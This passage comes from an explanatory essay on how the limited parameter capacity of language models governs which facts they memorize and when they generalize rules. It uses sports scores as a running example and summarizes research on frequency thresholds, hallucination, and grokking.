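Capacity also appears to limit what full-sized language models know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. The share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although models have improved greatly at reasoning. Li attributes this to better training methods being able to compress skills but not facts. General knowledge might narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities,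 but the model must have stored the 9 bits of information needed to pick the right one.

### Room for scores

At 2 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. A Premier League score takes about 4.25 bits, so this is enough for some 470 million scores. The scores from thirty seasons would take about 48,000 bits, which about 24,000 parameters could hold.

These numbers leave out the bits needed to identify each match. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) points out that if a memory can answer M out of N possible questions, recording which ones takes about log₂(N choose M) bits, where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M things from N. If the network holds a score for one in every thousand combinations of clubs and date that someone might ask about, identifying each match takes 11.4 bits, more than twice as many as storing its score.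 The network could still hold about 128 million scores, far more than there are famous matches.

Famous results therefore take little capacity to store, but the rest of the training text draws on the same limited capacity. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, this model has one bit of capacity for every 940 training tokens. Storing a single 4.25-bit score uses the capacity available, on average, for 4,000 tokens of text.

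In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) observed this competition in very small networks. One with about 6,000 parameters learned 50 capital cities perfectly, but a network of the same design recalled only 88 percent of them when its training text also included simple arithmetic.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger effect when they mixed biographies with junk text. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, apparently because the network could then identify which text contained facts worth storing. The name of a news site at the top of a match report might work the same way. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that small networks favor common or simple tasks at the expense of rare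 and complex ones.

### Partial recall

A network can store part of a fact. Paudel and Sheshappanavar deliberately gave their networks more facts than they could hold, at 2.25 bits per parameter. Their larger 16-bit networks learned people's day and year of birth almost perfectly, but generally did no better than chance on the month.

When memory is short, storing every fact partially can produce fewer errors than storing some facts exactly and forgetting the rest. Suppose each fact has ten equally likely answers, so that storing one exactly takes 3.32 bits, but the memory has only half that much per fact. If it stores half of the facts exactly and guesses the others, 45 percent of its answers will be wrong. Under the formula that Wang and colleagues use, the lowest possible error rate is about 26 percent. A code can approach this rate by encoding many facts together, which makes all of them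 somewhat unreliable. Gradient descent may not find such a code, but when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on invented facts, its errors on those facts rose as they added more without adding trainable parameters.

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, recalled real economic results without internet access. They asked it for quarterly American figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers for each quarter. The table gives the model's typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

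| Series | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation over four quarters | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Quarterly GDP growth, annualized | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Quarterly industrial production growth, annualized | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model recalled unemployment and inflation well, especially for recent decades. For GDP and industrial production, it followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

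Some of this difference probably comes from how much each series fluctuates. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model that remembered roughly how each year went could fill in the quarters fairly accurately. The same rough memory would give large errors for industrial production, which can grow in one quarter and shrink in the next. Crane and colleagues similarly note that the larger errors before 1990 could reflect a shortage of text about those years or a more volatile economy. Errors also roughly doubled over the year before the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because fewer texts about those months existed when Anthropic trained it.

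Statisticians also revise GDP figures after first publishing them, so different texts give different figures for the same quarter. Crane and colleagues asked the model for each version and compared its answers with both published figures. When they asked for the revised figure, the best-fitting weights were 59 percent on the revised figure and 41 percent on the first release. When they asked for the first release, the weights were 34 percent on the revised figure and 66 percent on the first release. The wording of the question shifted the mixture but didn't separate the two versions. These weights describe the answers as a whole, so they don't show whether the model blends the two figures for each quarter or recalls one version for some quarters and the other for the rest.

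For the 2010s, the model was about twice as accurate on first releases as on revised figures, possibly because the press reports first releases much more widely. It may also have mixed up neighboring quarters. Its estimates tended to be higher when growth in the following quarter turned out unexpectedly strong, despite instructions to ignore later information. This pattern appeared only after Crane and colleagues controlled for other GDP figures, and they call the evidence preliminary.

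### Limited memory and false results

Limited memory can also lead a network to accept results that never happened. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a network that estimates the probability that a claim, such as "City beat Leeds 3-1 on 2 December 2026", is true. They assume the true claims are a small random sample of all the plausible ones, and that the network has seen every true claim in training. With unlimited memory, it could answer perfectly.

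The most efficient network uses the least memory for a given average surprise on true and false claims. Guo and Li prove that, with b bits of memory per true claim, such a network gives the same high confidence to every true claim and to a share 2^(−b) of the false claims, and gives the remaining false claims a probability of zero. Each additional bit per true claim halves the number of false claims that the network can't distinguish from true ones.

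Suppose that for every true claim there are 1,000 plausible false ones, which give the wrong score or date. With 5 bits per true claim, the network accepts about 31 false claims for each true one. With 10 bits it accepts about one, and with 15 bits about one for every 33 true claims. Using fewer bits to identify a match therefore makes the network confirm more results that never happened. Raising the confidence needed for acceptance doesn't help under this arrangement, because the accepted false claims have exactly the same confidence as the true ones. Other arrangements can accept fewer false claims with the same memory, but only by rejecting more true ones.

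Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers that had to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. A network with one parameter per string gave some unfamiliar strings the same high confidence as those in its training set, and the information it stored exceeded the theoretical minimum for its error rates by about 12 percent. They also trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, to distinguish 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from false ones with realistic publisher prefixes. Pretraining made this training faster but did not noticeably reduce the memory the model needed.

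Knowledge of football should also help only a little, because many false scores are as plausible as the true one. The theory treats all true claims alike, but a real network can use far more bits for a cup final than for a minor-league match from 1994. If it stores only a few bits about the minor match, it may confirm a wrong score as confidently as the right one.

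## How often a result must be repeated to be remembered

Networks with limited memory retain the score of a cup final but not the score of a minor match, mainly because the cup final score appears far more often in the training text. But frequent repetition isn't always enough. In one experiment, small networks were trained on each of 320,000 invented biographies about 3,000 times and could recall almost nothing from them, because the training included so much other text in between.

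### Which mentions a network can recall

When a network first encounters City's 2-0 result in training, it has to forecast the score. When it reads about the match in later documents, it may be able to recall the score. If the Cyprus Mail article repeats the score in its last paragraph, the network needs neither a forecast nor recall, because attention heads can copy "2-0" from the top of the article. Training therefore rewards recall only when the score appears again in other documents.

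Copying an answer from earlier in a text can conflict with recalling it from training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested models on passages that gave a country the wrong capital. Larger models in the Pythia family, whose training text is public, more often ignored the passage and answered from memory. Memorizing a capital that the training text rarely mentions took a larger model than memorizing one it mentions often. When a model can copy a score from earlier in an article, it already gives the right score a high probability, so training has little to correct. Twenty repeats in one article should therefore help a model remember the score much less than one mention in each of twenty articles.

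Developers often train a network on most of their web text only once. The network then predicts each document before training has adjusted any parameters on it, so it must predict every result in the corpus at least once without having memorized it. Even a network with unlimited memory would have to forecast all 380 scores of a Premier League season once, and knowing the clubs' strengths would reduce its loss by about 0.26 bits per score. On a second pass through the same text, this knowledge would no longer help that network, because it would already have memorized every score.

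One reading is rarely enough for the network to store a score, so modeling the clubs' strengths usually keeps improving its predictions well beyond the first mention. If the network needs a hundred mentions before it can recall a result, modeling the clubs' strengths helps it predict the score in all hundred, and in every mention if it never stores the result.

Developers also remove duplicates from the training text. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from prompts, summarizes the main findings. Exact duplicates made up 6.7 percent of C4, a general web corpus, and 18.6 percent of RealNews, a news corpus. When exact repeated passages were removed, models recited about a tenth as much text word for word. Copies with small changes still added to memorization, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

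If forty newspapers print the same agency report, removing duplicates can reduce forty mentions of the score to one. It doesn't remove reports that journalists wrote separately, or previews of City's next match that mention the 2-0. A famous result therefore keeps most of its mentions, while a minor match that appears only in one syndicated report may be left with a single mention, whose score the network has to forecast. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that carefully removing duplicates often improves models overall as well as reducing memorization.

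### Repetition and word-for-word memory

The simplest studies of repetition test whether a model can continue a passage from its training text. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) prompted Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, with 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. Memorization rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 repetitions to 100 helped about as much as going from 1 to 10. Passages that a standard compression program could shrink substantially needed fewer repetitions.

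Duan and colleagues also found passages that the model could continue after training on them only once. Some seemed to vanish at one stage of training and return at a later one, although the model had not been trained on them again. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring them back. Such passages are hard to reconcile with any rule that requires a minimum number of mentions, but they were rare. The paper's examples are also an automatic notice from an Ubuntu help channel and a website disclaimer, which probably exist in many slightly different versions. Duan and colleagues excluded passages that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training text, but looser copies could have remained.

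The number of repetitions a network needs also changes during training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) used sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common sequence appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. In networks with 12 layers, the number of readings needed to memorize the sequence at rank k fell roughly as k^(−0.7). The hundredth sequence therefore needed about one twenty-fifth as many readings as the first, so the network learned it after about four times as much training, rather than a hundred times as much. The largest network, with 57 million parameters, could learn some sequences from a single reading. The number of readings needed stopped falling beyond a certain rank, which was higher for larger networks.

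### Three thousand readings without learning

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied facts instead of passages, using invented biographies much like Allen-Zhu and Li's. A program reworded and reordered the details each time a biography appeared in training. Gu and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on a mix of these biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They gave each network the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact answers as correct.

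The table shows results for networks with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens of text that included biographies of 320,000 people. The share of biographies in the text determined how many times each person's biography appeared.

| Biographies' share of the text | Readings of each biography | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | about 300 | 7.3% |
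| 35% | about 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | about 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | about 450 | 58.1% |

At a 20 percent share, the network's accuracy after 200 readings of each biography was close to the 0.4 percent expected from random guessing. Gu and colleagues trained on the same mixture for 16 times as long, showing the network each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. But at a 40 percent share, the network got two fifths of the answers right after 400 readings.

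Lack of storage capacity wasn't the problem either, because the biographies contain roughly 15 million bits and a network of this size can hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

The threshold is somewhat gradual. With shares above 40 percent, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in simple proportion as the share fell. Below that, it grew exponentially or faster. At 25 percent, reaching 40 percent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as a power law fitted to the higher shares had predicted. Longer training might eventually get some of the facts into the network, but the amount needed soon becomes impractical.

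Larger networks showed the same jump. In one with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30 percent share and reached about 80 percent at a 40 percent share. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with fewer biographies. When they held the share fixed and varied the network's size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly.

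### Why the share of the text matters

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by treating a well-trained network as a learner that divides a fixed capacity of M bits to minimize its average surprise. This is like packing a knapsack with the items that have the highest value per kilogram, where weight is the bits of capacity used and value is the reduction in average surprise.

Let r be the share of the training text that consists of facts, and let p be the frequency of one particular fact within that share. The fact then has frequency f = r·p in the whole text. Each bit of capacity the network uses to store the fact reduces surprise by one bit whenever the fact comes up, so it saves f bits per prediction on average. This saving is the same for every bit until the network has stored the whole fact.

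The rest of the text behaves differently, because there is always something more to learn about it, with diminishing returns. Gu and colleagues assume that its average surprise falls with capacity as

C + A·M^(−α)

where C is the surprise that no amount of capacity can remove, A sets how much there is to gain, and α sets how quickly the gains shrink. The saving from one more bit is the slope of this curve, α·A·M^(−α−1). The rest of the text makes up a share 1 − r, so the network should store the fact only if

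r·p > (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−α−1)

When facts are a small part of the text, 1 − r is close to 1. The threshold frequency is then proportional to a power of the capacity:

f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

A small network gains more from using each bit of its capacity to learn ordinary language than to store a rare fact. A large network has already learned the most useful patterns in ordinary text, so it gains more from using an extra bit to store the rare fact. If all the facts are equally frequent, they become worth storing at the same network size, which explains the sudden jump in accuracy.

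Training time doesn't appear in the formula. Memorization depended on the number of mentions per token of text, and longer training doesn't change that number because it adds mentions of the fact and other text in the same proportion. Gu and colleagues also varied how many tokens the network processed before each parameter update, and this made little difference.

To test the formula, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some appearing much more often than others. The biographies made up 1 percent of the text. For each network, they recorded the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 percent. This threshold fell with network size as a power law with exponent 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of α + 1, and a separate fit to the surprise on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, fairly close to the measured one. A network ten times larger can store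 facts about 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one.

A network can learn more facts if developers remove some of them from the training data. The 410-million-parameter network learned nothing useful from 1.28 million biographies at a 20 percent share. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56 percent of the biographies at the same share, each remaining person came up more often, and accuracy rose to 39.8 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy was only 1.2 percent. The network read each biography about 89 times in the successful run and about 80 times in the failed one.

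The same approach worked on 275,000 real biographies from Wikipedia. Discarding half of them quadrupled the number of birth dates a network learned. Adding compact entries, each with only a name, a birth date and an occupation, worked better still. When these entries amounted to 30 percent of the original biographies' length, the network learned about 20 times as many dates, although the total share of biographical text had not changed. A page of final scores is similarly compact and can state dozens of results in the space of one match report.

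The theory describes the best possible division of capacity but doesn't explain how gradient descent arrives at it. Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism based on small tasks they inserted into the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Between examples of a rare task, updates from common text overwrite what a small model has learned about the task. In a larger model, these updates are weaker and interfere less, so learning accumulates across examples. When they inserted the same number of examples in batches instead of evenly, longer gaps between batches led to worse learning. Their tasks involved comparing and adding symbols rather than recalling single facts, but the same cycle of learning and forgetting would explain the 3,000 wasted readings.

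### Rules have thresholds too

Networks also have a threshold for learning rules. Gu and colleagues replaced some of the mathematical text in a training corpus with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. Accuracy again stayed near zero until the share of mathematical text or the size of the network passed a critical value. Above that value, one network solved 60 percent of new problems after seeing fewer than 5 percent of the possible ones, so it had learned a procedure rather than a list of answers.

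A rule has an advantage over a single fact because it helps predict every result it applies to. Suppose the text mentions each score in a league f times. Each bit used to store a score then saves f bits in predicting the text. Storing the strengths of 20 clubs takes about 60 bits and saves about 98 bits over one mention of each score in a season, so each bit used to store strengths saves about 1.6f bits. Home advantage takes about 7 bits to state and saves about 270 over thirty seasons, or roughly 40f for each bit stored.

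By this reasoning, a network should learn home advantage even from leagues whose scores appear at one-fortieth of the frequency needed to memorize them. It should also learn how strong the clubs are without memorizing any scores, but only in a narrower range of frequencies. Both predictions assume that the network can find these patterns, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

### Famous and obscure facts in real models

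Outside controlled experiments, researchers can't easily count every wording of a fact in a training corpus, so they mostly use substitutes. For PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, Gu and colleagues used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. For each model, they looked for the popularity above which it answered 60 percent of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, though the rate differed between families.

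The relationship is imprecise. When Gu and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95 percent interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. Also, page views measure how often people look something up, which may differ from how often texts state it.

Studies that do count facts in the training text find a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall across languages, and that this link appeared early in training and grew stronger. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed noticeably on rare ones.

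Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the accuracy of 16 of these models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to the formula

quality = σ(a·log₁₀ P + b·log₁₀ S + c)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

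This curve is much smoother than the jumps in Gu and colleagues' experiments, as expected, because a topic contains both famous and obscure papers, which cross the threshold at different model sizes. Frequency also seems to matter less here. Ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families, while ten times as much literature raised it by about 0.08. But a larger literature also contains more papers to remember, so a typical paper in a topic with ten times as many is not mentioned ten times as often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the two effects.

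Li sorted factual questions into seven tiers by the size of model that begins to answer them reliably. Naming the capital of Norway takes 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters, and naming the composer of the *Enigma Variations* takes 0.5 to 7 billion. Giving the year of the Battle of Hastings takes 7 to 32 billion, and giving the year Eliot, Maine, was founded takes 235 billion to a trillion. Naming the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) is estimated to take more than 10 trillion. The best models answer only about a quarter of the questions in that tier, some of them probably by luck.

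### Which results a model would store

There seems to be no public count of how often web text states particular match or election results, but a rough calculation can estimate how often a result would have to appear to be remembered. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter network succeeded with about 89 readings in 32 billion tokens and failed with 80, which puts its threshold near one mention per 380 million tokens. The table uses the measured exponent of 1.152 to extend this threshold to larger models, assuming a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3.

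The mention counts are illustrative guesses: a million for the winner of an American presidential election, 300,000 for the score of a World Cup final, 2,000 for an ordinary Premier League match, 50 for a lower-division match, and 3 for a vote in a local council.

| Parameters | Mentions needed | Results stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14,000 | Presidential election, World Cup final |
| 8 billion | 1,300 | The same, plus the Premier League match |
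| 70 billion | 110 | The same as at 8 billion |
| 1 trillion | 5 | All except the council vote |

Even if the guesses are wrong by a factor of three, the presidential election and the World Cup final stay above every threshold in the table. Only the largest model could memorize the result of the lower-division match, and such matches far outnumber famous ones. Most of these models would therefore have to forecast most results in the corpus every time they are mentioned.

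The thresholds are much less certain. For a network with 70 million parameters, the same rule gives a threshold of one mention per 50 million tokens, but Gu and colleagues' networks of that size began to learn at about one per 107 million. The rule is off by a factor of two over a sixfold change in size, and the table extends it over a change of more than 2,000-fold.

Scores may also need more mentions than biographies do. A biography contains about 46 bits of detail about one name. A score contains only about 4 bits, and identifying the match can take another 11. If the network used those 11 bits only for the score, each bit of capacity would be about a quarter as useful, and the score would need nearly four times as many mentions. For a famous match, the network can use the same 11 bits for the scorers, the stadium and everything else that people write about it.

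Tests of small models suggest that the table underestimates how many mentions a model needs to remember a fact. The Battle of Hastings must have far more than 1,300 mentions in a corpus of that size, yet in Li's tiers its date is at the edge of what an 8-billion-parameter model can recall.

The most direct evidence about results comes from a small test of sports questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter model, on science, history, culture and cinema. On facts from before its knowledge cutoff, the model answered 62 percent of the well-known questions and 33 percent of the obscure ones. Kazei also asked it 26 questions about winners in baseball's World Series, the Super Bowl and Grand Slam tennis. It got none of them right, including ten Kazei classed as well known.

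Even with only ten questions, a model that knew famous sports results as well as it knew other famous facts would miss all ten less than once in 10,000 tries. A model of this size needs about 7,700 mentions of a fact to remember it, according to the rule behind the table, and a World Series winner surely has more. Qwen's training text may have contained little about American sport. Results of annual competitions may also be unusually hard to store, because the network has to distinguish the 2009 World Series from dozens of others with almost the same name.

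The model's wrong answers were fluent and confidently worded. For the 2009 World Series, which the New York Yankees won, it answered that the St. Louis Cardinals had beaten the Yankees. For 2023, when the Texas Rangers won, it answered that the Los Angeles Dodgers had beaten the Chicago Cubs in seven games. The Dodgers and Cubs both play in the National League, which sends only one team to the World Series, so the model had neither stored the result nor applied the rule that makes this matchup impossible.

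## When training replaces stored cases with a rule

Researchers who want to know when networks learn a rule usually train small networks on data generated by a rule they chose, because nobody can list all the rules behind web text. The network can store the training cases or learn the rule, and its answers to new cases show which it has done.

### Sudden generalization in modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 gives 7, because the count starts again at 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. It soon answers every training sum correctly while failing on the others, so it must have stored the answers. Then, sometimes after many thousands of further steps without visible progress, it starts to get the other sums right. Power and colleagues, who first reported this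 in 2021, called it *grokking*. Other researchers later found that the trained networks add by trigonometry, in effect treating each number as an angle on the clock face.

The best-known explanation comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. It relies on *weight decay*, a common addition to training that penalizes large parameters. The network minimizes

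average surprise + α·½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. To give a right answer with more confidence, a network generally needs larger parameters, so the two terms pull against each other. Both the stored answers and the trigonometric method get every training sum right, but the method reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters. Once it has begun to form, training can lower the total by strengthening the method and weakening the stored answers. The improvement comes late because the method takes longer to form.

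Each additional training sum increases the parameter size a network needs to store the answers, but the trigonometric method already covers the new sum. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a *critical dataset size*, below which storage needs smaller parameters than the method and above which it needs larger ones. To check how parameter size depends on dataset size, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only store, and picked out others that relied almost entirely on trigonometry. To reach the same confidence, the networks with random answers needed larger parameters the more sums they had to learn, while the size of the dataset made no difference to the trigonometric ones.

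This is close to the break-even condition n(H₀ − H₁) > K with H₁ at zero, because the rule leaves no uncertainty. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, to store. A program for modular addition fits on one line, so it should take fewer bits than the stored answers after a few dozen sums. The estimated critical size was far larger, though still below 1,500 sums, about 12 percent of the total. Storing 1,500 answers takes roughly 10,000 bits. The size of a network's parameters doesn't convert directly into bits, but the gap suggests that a rule can be much more complex when a network implements it than when a person writes it down.

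The theory also predicted that if a network learned the rule from all the sums and then continued training on a small subset, it would lose the rule, because storage would again be more efficient. Nobody had reported this effect before, but tests confirmed it. Accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero once the subset was small enough, and the subset size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. In another test, 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended up with a mixture of rule and storage, and one of these answered 83 percent of new sums correctly.

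Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient solutions. They also point out that the sudden jump requires that there be no useful intermediate solution between a table of answers and the full rule, which is rarely true of language.

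Later studies have mostly confirmed how much the amount of data matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to the time networks took to generalize, in which doubling the data cuts that time by about three quarters, while doubling the network's capacity cuts it by only 17 percent. The study also reports a minimum weight decay below which networks never generalized. This seems to conflict with the finding that weight decay doesn't affect which solution a network ends up with. But the study counted a run as a failure if it hadn't generalized within 150,000 steps, and weak weight decay slows grokking, so some of the failed runs may have needed more time.

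The long delay between memorizing and generalizing may be specific to small datasets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares how long networks take to memorize modular sums with how long they take to generalize. Generalization lags only when a network is large enough to memorize the data first. A larger modulus means more sums to memorize, and the fitted trends predict that above a modulus of about 168, no network would consistently show the delay. A language model with plenty of data about a regularity therefore needn't memorize the cases before it learns the rule.

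### Stored problems and general methods

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different problems in the training data instead of the number of examples. Each problem has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A training sequence shows up to 16 inputs, each also a list of eight numbers, and after each input comes the output

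y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The network has to predict each output from the earlier pairs in the sequence. The hidden lists come from a fixed set, but the inputs and the noise are new every time.

A network can do this by storing all the hidden lists and working out which one fits the sequence so far, or by estimating w afresh with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that pulls estimates toward zero. Storing the lists gives better predictions on the training problems, but ridge regression also works for lists that weren't used in training.

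Networks trained on few problems behaved as if they had stored the lists. More training on the same problems made their predictions more like those of stored lists until the number of problems passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, above which more training made them more like those of ridge regression, even though stored lists would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled whenever the length of the hidden list doubled. Stronger weight decay lowered it, and so did using a much smaller network, presumably because a smaller network can store less.

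In what Raventós and colleagues call memorization, the network stores hidden quantities rather than results, because no output ever comes up twice. The equivalent in football would be to store a strength for every club, and the alternative would be to estimate a club's strength from the results quoted earlier in the text. A division of 20 clubs is far below a threshold of this kind, so a network that reads a lot about the Premier League would probably store the strengths. Estimating strength from quoted results is more useful for the many clubs that the network has rarely read about.

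### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Oddly, a network can end up with a method that predicts its training data less well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this with a formula that also predicts when the network will switch methods. They tested the formula on regression problems like those above, a classification task and a simpler game with urns.

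In the urn game, a program fills a set of urns with eight kinds of balls in random proportions. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, with each ball put back after it is drawn. The memorizing predictor has stored the proportions in every urn and uses the draws so far to estimate which urn they come from. The generalizing predictor uses only the counts from the current sequence. After n draws, of which c were red, it gives red a probability of (c + 1)/(n + 8) on the next draw, so four reds in ten draws give a forecast of 5/18, or about 28 percent.

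The formula gives the log odds that the network behaves like the memorizing predictor:

η = γ·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training sequences, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all the urns, so K_M grows with the number of urns. A standard S-shaped function turns η into a weight between 0 and 1. The network's forecast is the weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts.

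When α is 0 and β is 1, this is a description-length comparison, where the loss saved over N steps must exceed the extra length of the more complex predictor. The constants adjust the comparison to real networks. A positive α makes later training count less than earlier training, β sets how much complexity counts, and γ sets the scale.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network counts balls. The memorizing predictor fits better, and this advantage adds up with further training until it outweighs the predictor's complexity and the network switches to memorizing. Adding urns delays the switch because the list gets longer. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch, which grows more than proportionally with the number of urns. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time.

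Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to a few of the networks' predictions and tested the formula on others, for 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and problem size. Wider networks had a lower β and memorized more. The formula accounted on average for 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions on regression problems and did about as well on the urns. This is a very good fit for a formula with three constants and no access to the networks' parameters. However, the researchers had designed the tasks so that two strategies were clearly the best and they could write down both, whereas nobody could list the candidate strategies for match reports.

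The account also changes the meaning of the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their networks drift slowly toward memorization even with a large number of urns, so the threshold may partly mark the point beyond which the switch to memorization takes longer than the experiment. They add that the switch could never happen if the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts.

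Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds in the number of Markov chains used to generate the training sequences. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the chains before the general method has time to form. Between the thresholds, the general method forms first, but with enough training, memorization replaces it. Above the upper threshold, the network seems to keep the general method permanently because it can't reliably represent so many chains. Below the upper threshold, halving the distance to it makes the general method last about four times as long.

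*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) found a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of documents generated from a set of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, and it lasts longer before being replaced as topics are added. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold for regression still exists when the problems resemble one another, as real problems do.

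### Memorization beyond a known rule

Memorization is hard to measure in football because nobody knows exactly how well the best possible process model would predict a score. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured memorization in bits by using an invented language, for which they knew how well the best possible model would predict.

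Their language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word each from categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or the end. A network that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over all 60 words at each position, for a total surprise of 6·log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A network that has learned the grammar perfectly still can't predict which word from each category will appear, so its total surprise is log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits. If a network's surprise on its training sentences is lower than this, it must have stored something about those particular sentences.

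The training sentences used half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E words. Early in training, surprise fell toward 20.93 bits at the same rate for these sentences and for sentences with new combinations, so the networks were learning the grammar and storing almost nothing else. The smallest network's surprise stayed at that level. The larger two later predicted the training sentences better than is possible from the grammar alone, and their predictions for new combinations got worse. By the end, the largest gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than a new one that was just as grammatical.

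Memorizing the training sentences offered very little gain. Even a perfect record of all one million would leave log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits of surprise per sentence, an average saving of one bit. The networks also had no weight decay and trained on each sentence about 128 times, far more often than a language model trains on most of its text.

This order is the opposite of the one seen in grokking. It also differs from the suggestion by Morris and colleagues that networks start to generalize once they run out of room to memorize. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a plausible reason why networks often learn a rule first. Every example that follows the rule changes the parameters in the same direction, while only repetitions of a particular case help the network store it. Word categories are easy to learn this way, but the trigonometric method is harder to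 find, so the network starts by memorizing the table of sums.

### Rules, facts and a record of the training data

A model that knows a rule may still have to store facts that the rule doesn't determine. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information that a trained model W holds about its training set S into three parts:

I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

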